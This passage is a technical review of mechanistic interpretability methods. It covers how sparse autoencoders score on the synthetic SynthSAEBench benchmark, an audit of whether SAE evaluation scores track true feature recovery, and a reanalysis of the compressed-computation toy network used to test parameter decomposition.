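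The ranking also depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK and JumpReLU reach an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.86 for Matryoshka. BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC than Matryoshka (0.753 against 0.746), partly because more of the Matryoshka SAE's latents almost never fire at low L0. BatchTopK and JumpReLU have a better F1 at 20 than at 25, although 25 is the correct L0 for the features they should represent. The documentation attributes this to absorption, which reduces the number of latents an SAE needs.

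Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking on the same benchmark, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. They used their own training settings. Their SAEs were probably wider too, since their TopK SAE reached an MMCS of 0.825 at k = 100, and an SAE with 4,096 latents could reach only about 0.35 if the average covers all 16,384 features. The Matryoshka SAE's lead may therefore hold only for narrow SAEs or particular training settings.

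### The gap to supervised probes

A low F1 could mean that interference has made the firings unreadable. To check this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each of the 4,096 most common features, using the planted firings as labels. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, so a method that reads each feature along a single direction can recover nearly all of the information.

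The comparison gives the probes an advantage because the researchers chose each probe's threshold to maximize its F1, while an SAE latent counts as active whenever its value is above zero. Some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 could come from latents that activate too easily rather than latents that represent the wrong thing.

Later results support this explanation. Bart Bussmann, who helped develop the Matryoshka SAE, used AI agents to search for improvements and reported an F1 of 0.989. The method they found switches off any active latent that doesn't contribute enough to the reconstruction. This removes about a third of the active latents without changing the learned directions.

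### Why Matching Pursuit gains from superposition

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the 16,384 features. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap more, and explained variance fell for every type of SAE except Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose, but its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it overfits, using chance overlaps between directions to reconstruct the data without learning the features.

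A step-by-step search benefits from crowding even when its dictionary is completely wrong. In the earlier calculation, 25 steps of a search through 4,096 random directions would remove about three-quarters of a vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but only about a fifth in 1,536.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this is why SAEs with simple encoders are hard to beat, despite O'Neill and colleagues' proof that such encoders cannot be perfect. A more powerful encoder can also make better use of wrong directions.

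### Changing correlation, frequency and hierarchy

The overall ranking held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed other settings. Matryoshka still scored best on MCC and F1, and Matching Pursuit still scored best on reconstruction. The main exception was the test with highly variable amplitudes described earlier.

Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 and had mixed effects on MCC. They raised explained variance for every SAE type except Matryoshka, which had more dead latents. Hedging would produce this pattern.

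The experiment tested a narrower range of correlations than its settings suggest. It varied the scale s from 0 to 0.25, but the generator shrinks all the weights if the shared factors would account for more than 99% of any feature's variance. With 16,384 features and 25 factors, this happens once s exceeds about 0.13. Raising s further has no effect, so typical correlations never exceed about 0.08. The small effects are therefore weak evidence about strongly correlated features.

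Changing the number of shared factors from 1 to 100 had almost no effect. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's formula, this changes the strength of the correlations only from about 0.006 to 0.056, so the correlations were weak throughout. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the result unsurprising because the number of factors doesn't change the strength of the correlations, but that contradicts their formula.

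SynthSAEBench also tested a deeper hierarchy, with two children per parent and six levels below the top, and separately multiplied all frequencies by a common factor, scaling the SAEs' L0 to match. Both changes left the ranking broadly the same. SynthSAEBench reports no run without a hierarchy, so the results don't show how much of the SAEs' error is due to it.

### Is it an easy case?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that each feature is a direction and that each activation vector is a sum of a few features, and here both assumptions are true by construction. An SAE that fails here should have "little hope" on a language model. Success proves much less, because a real model may break the assumptions. Since SAEs fail even when features are linear, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the SAEs and their training are the bottleneck when SAEs do poorly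 on language models.

The argument is well supported for F1. The probes show that the firings are readable, and Bussmann's result shows that an SAE with better inference can identify them. The standard SAEs' low scores are therefore due to the SAEs, not to missing information in the data.

The recommended width, however, limits how high MCC can go. In a comment on *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes training a decoder with 4,096 latents on the planted firings, which is equivalent to having a perfect encoder. Its MCC was about 0.87. The best standard SAE reached 0.79, so identifying every firing correctly would close less than half of its gap to a perfect score.

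Hedging explains at least part of this limit. Suppose a parent has a latent but its four children do not, and each child is active in a quarter of the parent's samples. If all five features have equal amplitudes, the direction that minimizes the squared error is the parent's direction plus a quarter of each child's. Its cosine with the parent's direction is about 0.89. This applies to most features on the second level below the top, because they are among the 4,096 most common features and their children are not.

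Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this the problem to solve, since they expect SAEs for language models to be too narrow as well. That is reasonable, but a low MCC then reflects a narrow SAE combined with squared error, rather than a failure to handle linear features as such. Nobody knows whether real SAEs miss a similar share of the active features. Repeating the test with 16,384 latents could separate the two causes.

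Random directions could also make the benchmark harder than a real network in one respect. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, the directions depended on which features occurred together, and this reduced interference. SynthSAEBench sets its directions without using co-occurrence. Its optimization reduces all overlaps equally, and with this many features per dimension it can lower interference by only about 2%. If language models arrange their features more efficiently, an SAE could fail on the benchmark because of interference that is absent in those models.

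The trees also complicate scoring, because a complete chain of four features is usually active. An SAE that used one latent for the whole chain would often need fewer active latents to describe a sample than one that used a latent for each planted feature. An SAE with 4,096 latents can't do this for all 8,192 possible chains, but it can for some, and the score then counts a compact description as an error. A feature in a language model might also nearly always occur with one of its subtypes, but here the pattern comes from targets that the generator cannot meet.

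A method's failure on SynthSAEBench is evidence against it, but researchers need to investigate the cause before rejecting the method for language models. Testing each suspected cause is fairly easy because the generator has a separate setting for it.

### When improvements carry over

Two attempts to improve SAEs on the benchmark show that gains may or may not carry over to language models. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 run experiments in a loop with occasional guidance. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84.

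One of the changes adds a correction to the encoder. The SAE makes a first reconstruction, encodes the remaining error, and adds 0.3 times the result to its latents before choosing which ones to keep. More than three corrections made the latents worse even though explained variance rose, much as in Matching Pursuit.

On language models, the correction seemed to break the SAEs at a weight of 0.3, and at lower weights Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. Chanin suspected that the search had adapted too closely to this one generator and planned to test a range of generators next. Bussmann had not tested the other method on language models.

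Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, had more success with BeFOND, a method that has no trained encoder. It repeatedly updates its latents for each sample, so that when one latent explains part of the input, overlapping latents become less active. It also adjusts its learning rule so that it learns the directions of rare features no more slowly than those of common ones. On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND recovered more accurate directions than standard SAEs and detected rare features better, and its advantage grew as superposition increased.

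The improvement carried over to Gemma 2 2B, where BeFOND beat the standard SAEs both at classifying texts with few latents and at changing one fact without changing others. With about 524,000 latents, it matched Google's published SAEs on classification after training on about 6 million tokens, while Google's were trained on 8 billion. These results also show that a more powerful way of inferring latents doesn't have to overfit as Matching Pursuit does.

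### Matching the settings to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched two properties of the generator to language models. The first is the length of the activation vectors, which averages 28 with a standard deviation of 5, as in layer 10 of Pythia-160M. Matching the length does little to determine the other settings. With 34 active features, an average length of 28 requires amplitudes of almost 5, but 100 active features with amplitudes of 2.8 would give the same length.

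The second is how closely the directions are packed. For each feature, they took the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other, then averaged over all features. The result was about 0.15. For random directions, it is roughly

√(2 ln N / D).

The paper omits the factor of 2 from this approximation, which would give 0.11 instead of 0.16 for the standard configuration. Its figure of 0.15 is unaffected because it comes from the exact distribution. The approximation depends only on the logarithm of the number of features, so the number of dimensions matters far more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would be packed about as closely as the 16,384 features here.

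The billion is an assumption. The measure also covers only each feature's closest neighbor, while interference depends on how many features are active at once as well. By the compressed-sensing rule used earlier, 34 active features out of 16,384 need about 210 dimensions, up to a constant factor, and the generator has 3.7 times that number. If latents are treated as features, the Gemma SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues had only 2.3 times the number the rule requires. SynthSAEBench may therefore be less crowded than a real model even if its directions are packed as closely.

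The other settings have no measurements from language models to match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deeply they are nested. The Zipf frequencies are based on the observation that word and concept frequencies follow power laws. The generator also leaves out features that need more than one direction, and its feature directions have no structure beyond random overlap.

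### Agreement with language-model results

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also defend the benchmark's realism by pointing to five results that it shares with tests on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but relatively poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs have the opposite pattern.
- SAE latents are worse classifiers than supervised probes.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
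- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.

The first has the most independent support. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025), a set of tests for SAEs on language models, found that Matryoshka SAEs do slightly worse on traditional scores but much better at separating concepts. The announcement on Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page reports that they did best on five of eight measures, but Chanin later found two of those measures to be unreliable.

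The agreement may also be partly due to the benchmark's design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included nested features because SAEs were known to struggle with them, and Matryoshka SAEs were invented for nested features. The group sizes in their Matryoshka SAE also happen to resemble the generator's hierarchy. The SAE has nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the top three levels of the generator's trees have 128, 512 and 2,048 features. Each group includes the smaller ones, so only the first matches exactly, but someone working with a real model wouldn't know how many top-level features to allow for. The deeper hierarchy also had 128 trees, so it did not test the effect of a mismatch.

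The trade-off between precision and recall is weak evidence because almost any generator would produce it. When more latents fire, they detect more of the true firings but also add more false ones. The gap between SAEs and supervised probes is also unsurprising, since only the probes are trained on labels.

The Matching Pursuit result is more informative, because nothing in the generator was designed to produce it and it suggests a mechanism that researchers can look for elsewhere. But the same ranking can have different causes in synthetic data and in a language model. Matryoshka SAEs might perform better on a language model because its features are nested, or because the groups help training in some other way, and researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using a generator with planted trees.

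## Testing the evaluation scores themselves

Agreement between SynthSAEBench and tests on language models means little if the scores used on language models are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin tested three of these scores from SAEBench by rebuilding them for the SynthSAEBench generator and checking whether SAEs that recovered the planted features better also scored higher.

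### Three scores and their planted versions

Sparse probing tests how well a few latents can classify texts. Researchers find the k latents whose average activation differs most between, say, French and other texts, then train a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts.

In the planted version, the classifier has to tell whether a particular feature, such as feature 1,347, is active. Some of the 92 tasks combine two or three features, because a single concept may correspond to several features in a network. For example, a network could represent the letter L with one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l.

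Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted concept from a classifier. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, give the example of a classifier that has to tell professors from nurses, but whose training data contain only male professors and female nurses. The classifier can therefore rely on gender instead of profession. Researchers switch off the N latents most closely associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data:

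SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

With the best SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M, accuracy on profession rose from 0.72 to 0.91. If an unbiased classifier reached 0.95, the SCR would be 0.83. In the planted version, one feature replaces profession and another replaces gender. These features come from different trees, so they can be active together or separately.

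Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. Researchers switch off the N latents that matter most to one classifier, and the score is that classifier's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the others. If the dentist classifier's accuracy falls by 0.20 and the others' by 0.03 on average, the TPP score is 0.17. In the planted version, four children of the same parent replace the professions, because only one can be active at a time.

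### What each control can reveal

Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering the five types in SynthSAEBench at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Chanin assumed that these SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common planted features and cannot learn the other 12,288. The test also included several controls.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| An SAE with random weights | Whether the score is low for an SAE that has learned nothing |
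| Random weights, with a threshold that keeps L0 near 25 | Whether the score depends on learning or only on L0 |
| A trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents | Whether the score depends on the directions |
| A perfect oracle, with the planted directions and exact coefficients of the 4,096 most common features | Whether the best possible SAE gets the best score |
| Tasks about features out of reach | Whether the score can rise for reasons other than feature recovery |

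Two of these controls also work on a real model, because making an SAE worse doesn't require knowing the true features. Chanin applied both controls to a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The table includes a later version of probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
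| Probing, 113 data sets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the directions that an SAE's latents write hardly changes the probing and interpretability scores, because these depend only on the latents' firings. An SAE whose latents all write the wrong directions can therefore still get a perfect score. The SCR and causal editing scores fall clearly. TPP also falls, but the drop is less convincing because its score for the original SAE varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.029.

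The shuffled decoder also shows a limitation of the MCC. Shuffling changes which latent has which direction but not the set of directions, so the MCC stays the same. A high MCC therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent writes the direction of the feature it fires on, even with planted features.

### Which scores follow true quality

For each score, Chanin calculated the Spearman rank correlation with the MCC and with F1. The correlation is 1 if the score ranks the SAEs in the same order as the true measure, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The results below are for the 35 trained SAEs, without the controls.

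| Score | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing, single features | k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations | k = 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Probing, combinations | k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP | N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

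Probing did best, but its highest correlation, +0.87, was with 16 latents. The SAEBench paper focuses on one latent, for which the correlations were 0.48 and 0.70. With 16 latents, single features were too easy to detect, and accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

For single features out of reach, probing scores correlated with the MCC at only 0.01 to 0.23, as expected if probing measures what the SAE has learned. Noise may explain part of this, because noisy scores have weaker correlations whatever they measure. A feature with a frequency of 0.001 is active in only about 60 of the 60,000 samples Chanin used to build the tasks, far fewer than the 512 positive training examples Chanin aimed for.

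TPP failed this control. Its correlation with the MCC was higher for features out of reach than for those within reach (+0.42 versus −0.03 for N = 10). Chanin suggests that TPP responds to some kind of mixing between the two groups.

L0 may also be part of the explanation. As L0 rises, the MCC of these SAEs tends to rise or level off, while F1 falls for most types. A score that simply increased with L0 would therefore correlate positively with the MCC and negatively with F1, as TPP does at N = 500. Tests on language models also suggest a link between TPP and L0. In SAEBench, TPP favored SAEs with an L0 above 400, and Karvonen and colleagues found that an untrained SAE with an L0 of about 9,000 did fairly well. Probing for combinations correlates positively with both the MCC and F1, so L0 alone cannot explain its success.

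The planted TPP tasks also test only features from the rarest third of the 4,096, because all the sibling groups come from the lowest level of the trees. An SAE could be better overall without being better at these features.

SCR correlated well with true quality at N = 10, but even there it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because the oracle has only one latent for each feature. Most of the ten latents that researchers switch off therefore belong to features other than the unwanted one, and losing them can harm the classifier. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over several latents may benefit more from having ten switched off. This could also explain the negative correlation at N = 500, where researchers switch off 12% of all latents.

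SCR also depends on how the classifier is trained. Chanin varied the batch size, the number of examples the classifier processes before each update. With the controls included, SCR's correlation with the MCC was 0.79 at a batch size of 16 and 0.54 at 64. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that large batches could prevent a classifier for Gemma 2 2B from learning the gender signal, and removing a signal that a classifier has not learned cannot improve it.

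### How much depends on the generator

Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the generator, training only five new SAEs and drawing one set of tasks for each, instead of the three sets used for the standard version. The table shows how the MCC correlates with SCR at its usual setting and with the scores for probing single features with 16 latents.

| Generator | SCR, trained SAEs | SCR, with controls | Probing, trained SAEs | Probing, with controls |
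|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 35 SAEs | +0.65 | +0.64 | +0.49 | +0.58 |
| Amplitudes 2.5 times as variable | +0.90 | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.98 |
| Frequencies halved | +0.30 | +0.55 | 0.00 | +0.68 |
| Frequencies 1.5 times as high | −0.10 | +0.13 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

Chanin argues that noise in the choice of tasks can't explain why SCR's correlation ranges from +0.90 to −0.10 across the generator variants. But using only five SAEs also adds noise. Swapping two neighbors in a perfect ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90. By a rough calculation, both extremes are within about 1.2 standard errors of 0.65, the result for the standard generator. The results therefore don't establish that SCR's reliability depends on the generator, but they give little reason to trust SCR on a new generator.

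Chanin attributes probing's correlation of 0.00 in one variant to an irregular relationship between MCC and L0, but treats SCR's correlation of −0.10 as a failure of the score. Five SAEs are too few to support such different conclusions from two similar correlations.

Including the controls makes the correlations look more stable, partly because the controls are easy to rank. A score that put the oracle first, the two random SAEs last, and the other six in random order would have an average correlation of 0.70 with the MCC. At N = 10, TPP reached 0.65 to 0.77 in the three variants for features within reach, compared with 0.18 in the standard version. The higher values are about what this partly random ranking would achieve, so they are weak evidence that TPP can tell good trained SAEs from mediocre ones.

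The negative control for probing also changed. With the controls included, the correlation for single features out of reach was 0.23 in the standard version, 0.73 with higher frequencies and 0.67 with more variable amplitudes. Chanin's explanation is that if a feature is active often enough, a probe can detect it through correlated latents even when it has no latent of its own. This fits the higher-frequency variant but not the variable-amplitude one, which leaves the frequencies unchanged.

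SCR ranked a perfect SAE below imperfect ones, and at N = 500 it tended to rank better SAEs lower, so neither a high SCR nor an improvement in SCR guarantees better features. One configuration is enough to show that a score can fail, but not how often this happens on language models. The reported results for the variants cover SCR only at N = 10, so the evidence for its clearest failure, at N = 500, comes from a single generator.

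### Scores that fall during training

Tests on language models provide evidence that does not depend on the synthetic data generator. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B, saving each SAE at 28 points. Reconstruction and probing improved throughout training. The next table compares how TPP and SCR changed after the first 100 million tokens with the results on planted features.

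| Score | Correlation with MCC on planted features | Trend during training on Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | rises for all four SAEs |
| TPP, N = 100 | +0.46 | falls for all four |
| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | falls for all four |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | falls for both BatchTopK SAEs |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | falls for all four |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | falls for all four |

When many latents are switched off, SCR falls as SAEs train longer. It also tends to be lower for better SAEs on data with planted features, where quality is known. Together, these results suggest a problem with the score in this setting. The fall alone could instead mean that longer training makes SAEs worse at separating concepts.

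The evidence against TPP is less consistent. At large N, TPP scores correlate positively with the MCC on planted features but fall during training on Gemma. At N = 10, the pattern reverses. No setting passes both tests, but the synthetic results do not explain why the scores fall on the real model.

Karvonen and colleagues had found that their scores rose during training, but they trained their SAEs on only 200 million tokens, and SCR reached 85% of its final value after the first 20 million. The SAEBench checks stopped at 500 million tokens. Scores can therefore rise quickly at first and then slowly decline, so Chanin's trends don't show untrained SAEs scoring better than trained ones, as the audit suggests.

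TPP is also noisy at N = 10. Chanin ran it five times on the same public SAE, changing only the random seed, and got an average score of 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. By Chanin's formula, the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the average score. For probing with one latent on 113 data sets, a difference of 0.004 is enough.

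Even that version of probing has trouble telling similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starts. Differences between the variants explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores for probes using one or five latents, and most of the rest came from fluctuations during training.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Practice since then has been mixed. Vafaii and colleagues report probing on 113 tasks and causal editing, with five training runs for each result. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), published six months after the audit, still includes both scores.

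### Scores that need words

Planted features cannot be used to test the interpretability score, because they have no verbal meaning for a language model to describe. They also cannot be used to test causal editing, which requires a language model whose answers can change.

Chanin could therefore check only whether these two scores are repeatable, improve during training and distinguish between SAEs. Both passed the first two checks. Between repeated runs, the interpretability score varied by 0.5% and the combined causal-editing score by 0.2%. But a score can be repeatable without measuring feature recovery, and planted features cannot show how much trained SAEs should differ in interpretability from the frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues.

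## When the planted mechanism was not there, in the case of compressed computation

Some interpretability tools look for mechanisms, the computations a network performs on its features. Testing such a tool requires a network whose mechanism is already known. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. Researchers tested two methods on this network, but its mechanism turned out not to be the one they had assumed.

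### Splitting a network's weights

Both methods are forms of parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one sample. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method Braun and colleagues introduced, estimates how much each component affects the output for a sample and removes all but the most important ones. It trains the components until this reduced network gives nearly the same output as the original.

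*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) proposed a successor, SPD, which breaks each weight matrix into rank-one pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. For each sample, SPD predicts how far it can shrink each piece without changing the output, and tests these predictions by shrinking the pieces by random amounts.

Both teams began with the network from Toy Models of Superposition. Column i of its weight matrix W matters only when feature i is active, so the right answer is one component per column. They measured the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) between columns and components, and the ratio of their lengths.

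| Features and dimensions | MMCS, APD | MMCS, SPD | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 2 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 in 10 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

The larger network is the better test. According to the appendix of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, each feature was active with probability 0.05 and had an amplitude between 0 and 1. With 40 features, only 31% of the nonempty samples have exactly one active feature, compared with 90% for five. SPD therefore had to separate features that were often active together to get its perfect score on the larger network.

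Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two steps of the network. The whole matrix is used whenever any feature is active, so a method should not split it by feature. The researchers knew the right answer because they had inserted the matrix themselves. SPD found two pieces for the matrix in the small network and ten in the large one, the minimum needed to rebuild it. APD failed this test.

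### 100 functions and 50 neurons

In the compressed-computation network, each of 100 features is active with probability 0.01 and has a value between −1 and 1. For each feature i, the network has to output

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

A matrix W_E first gives every feature a random direction of length 1 in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Training does not change this matrix. The 50 neurons read from the space and add their results back to it, and the transpose of W_E then reads out the 100 outputs:

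ŷ = W_Eᵀ (W_E x + W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x))

The term W_E x inside the brackets is a residual connection, meaning that it bypasses the neurons. Braun and colleagues expected it to supply xᵢ, which would leave only ReLU(xᵢ) for the neurons to compute.

A naive solution would use one neuron for each of 50 features and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss, and several neurons contributed to each output. Braun and colleagues therefore assumed that it computed all 100 functions by sharing neurons among them, and that the correct decomposition had one component per function.

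Sharing neurons in this way is called computation in superposition. Like storage in superposition, it should work only if few features are active at once. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network depended less on sparsity than it should, but their experiments on this were inconclusive. They called what the network did "compressed computation" to avoid claiming that it was the same as computation in superposition.

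They had also chosen 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the naive solution at that size, while fewer dimensions produced more interference and a higher loss.

### Two methods with different answers

APD found components that each computed the function for one feature, using roughly the same neurons as the original network. Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random. The output changed little when they kept the components for the active features, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too.

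The match was imperfect, partly because APD needs a target for the average number of active components. Each sample had one active feature on average. With a target of 1.28, APD spread the computation for some features over several components, and with a target of 1, more components handled two features each. An SAE with the wrong L0 can make similar errors.

Both methods found one component per feature in the input weights W_in. In the output weights W_out, APD again found one component per feature, about 100 in total, while SPD found 50 pieces that seemed to form a single component used for every feature.

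Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that they were at first unsure which answer was right. They favored SPD's because it reproduced the network's computations more cleanly, and they blamed APD's answer on a poorly chosen target. That is a reasonable argument, but it uses the quality of the method to decide which answer is right. A test with a known mechanism is supposed to evaluate methods by whether they find that mechanism.

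The agreement on W_in is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a matrix reads 100 sparse features and gives each one some weight, a component that reads a single feature is needed only when that feature is active. A good method should therefore find 100 components in W_in regardless of what the neurons compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested which pieces mattered for each feature by setting that feature to 0.75 and all others to zero. These one-hot probes are easy to read, but they cover only part of what the network does. In training, 26% of the samples had two or more active features, and half of all active values were negative. The probes cannot show whether a piece also matters when its feature is negative and ReLU(xᵢ) is zero, or whether its importance changes when another feature is active. SPD's training included these cases, but the probes did not test them separately.

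### An extra term in the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the residual connection does not supply exactly xᵢ. Bushnaq and colleagues refer readers to an earlier version of the analysis, which was public in 2025.

Multiplying out the network's formula gives

ŷ = W_EᵀW_E x + W_EᵀW_out ReLU(W_in W_E x).

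The residual connection therefore supplies W_EᵀW_E x. The diagonal entries of W_EᵀW_E are 1, because each feature's direction has length 1. The other entries are dot products between random directions, with a typical size of 1/√1000, or 0.032. If we write

M = I − W_EᵀW_E,

where I is the identity matrix, the residual connection supplies x − Mx. To reach the target x + ReLU(x), the neurons have to produce

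ReLU(x) + Mx.

Suppose the directions of features 1 and 2 have a dot product of 0.03, and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The residual connection then adds 0.03 to output 2, which should be zero, so the neurons have to subtract it. M describes this mixing for every pair of features.

The baseline for comparison is the loss of the naive solution without mixing. An active feature's value is uniform between −1 and 1, so the squared error from ignoring its function averages

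½ ∫ ReLU(x)² dx = ½ × ⅓ = 0.1667,

with the integral running from −1 to 1. The naive solution makes this error for half of the features and none for the rest, which gives an average of 0.0833. This figure is the loss divided by p, so that results at different frequencies can be compared.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained the 50 neurons directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, without the 1,000-dimensional space, so that they could change M freely.

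| Mixing matrix | Result when features are rare |
|---|---|
| M from the random directions | loss below 0.0833, as in the original network |
| Random M, standard deviation 0.02 | similar, and almost identical to the original if M is symmetric |
| Larger and larger random M | loss falls until the standard deviation reaches about 0.03, then rises |
| M = 0 | loss no lower than 0.0833 |
| M in training, then further training with M = 0 | loss returns to 0.0833 at once |

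In the last row, the advantage disappeared as soon as the labels were clean, so mixing had not helped training find a good way to share neurons that the network could then use without mixing. The original network performed its task better than the naive solution because of the mixing term, not because it had found a way to compute 100 clean ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

### Why mixing lowers the loss

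A trained network can benefit from the extra term, even though the term would raise the loss of a naive network that ignored it from 0.0833 to about 0.117. A short calculation for one-hot samples shows how this can happen.

The simplified network has no biases, so doubling a single positive feature value doubles the output. Its responses to the 100 features, each active alone with value 1, form a 100 × 100 matrix R. Everything passes through 50 neurons, so R has a rank of at most 50. With clean labels, R should equal the identity matrix, but the squared differences between the identity and any matrix of rank 50 add up to at least 50. Only half of the values are positive, their squares average ⅓, and the loss is an average over 100 outputs. The smallest possible loss is therefore

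50 × ½ × ⅓ / 100 = 0.0833.

The naive solution already reaches this minimum, so no network of this type can have a lower squared error on clean one-hot samples, however it shares its neurons.

With mixing, R should equal I + M for positive values. The identity matrix has the same strength in every direction, so a network with 50 neurons has to miss half of it. I + M is stronger in some directions than in others, so the network can reproduce the 50 strongest and miss less than half. If the neurons stay silent for negative values, the loss is

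(‖I + M − R‖² + ‖M‖²) / 600,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For a symmetric random M as large as the one in the original network, the best R gives a loss of roughly 0.064. This is a lower limit, because it ignores the fact that neuron activations cannot be negative. By the same formula, the most helpful mixing has a standard deviation of about 0.028, close to the turning point of 0.03 that Bhagat and colleagues found.

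The weights that Bhagat and colleagues examined fit this explanation. W_in was mostly nonnegative, and the neurons' input and output weights lay mainly within the 50 strongest directions of I + M. They also built weights from M alone, without training, by factoring M into two smaller matrices, one of them nonnegative. These weights beat the naive loss over a range of mixing strengths, but by less than the trained network did. The mixing term therefore explains where the advantage comes from, but they did not fully work out the network's mechanism.

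The formula also shows why the choice of 1,000 dimensions mattered. At this size, the mixing has a standard deviation of 0.032, which is close to the amount that reduces the loss most. In a much smaller space, the mixing would raise the loss overall, which is consistent with the higher loss that Braun and colleagues saw there. They chose a size at which the network beat the naive solution, and did not realize that the mixing helped at that size.

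### Different solutions for rare and common features

Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the feature frequency it was trained on. Bhagat and colleagues tested each one at many frequencies and found two kinds of solution.

| | Trained with p up to about 0.05 | Trained with p above about 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions learned | all 100, each at about 70% of full strength | about 50 at full strength, the rest barely |
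| Neurons per learned function | several | one |
| Beats the naive solution | on sparse samples | on dense samples |
| Source of the advantage | the mixing term | a nearly constant offset |

The offset replaces a bias, which would supply the average target for each ignored feature. This network has none, but when many features are active, it can use the active features' neurons to add a fairly steady positive amount to the ignored outputs. Bhagat and colleagues wrote such a solution by hand, and on clean labels it matched or beat the trained networks for common features.

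Networks trained only on one-hot samples learned nearly the same solution as those trained with p = 0.01 or less. The advantage therefore did not come from learning to handle several active features at once.

### A repaired network

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the network so that it did share neurons (*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*). They removed the residual connection, which makes M zero, and trained the network to compute ReLU(x) alone. It still learned the naive solution with squared error, and they then trained it on the fourth power of the error instead. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so two of the 100 were active on average.

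The fourth power penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. On one-hot samples with value 1, the naive solution makes 50 errors of size 1. A shared solution, which outputs every function at half strength and leaks a little into the other outputs, makes 100 errors of ½ and thousands of leaks of about 0.05. The squared errors add up to 50 in both cases, so squared error doesn't favor sharing. The fourth powers add up to 50 for the naive solution but only between 6 and 7 for the shared one.

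The trained network did even better, with a fourth-power loss 28 times lower than the naive solution's. It learned all 100 functions about equally well, and so did networks trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8.

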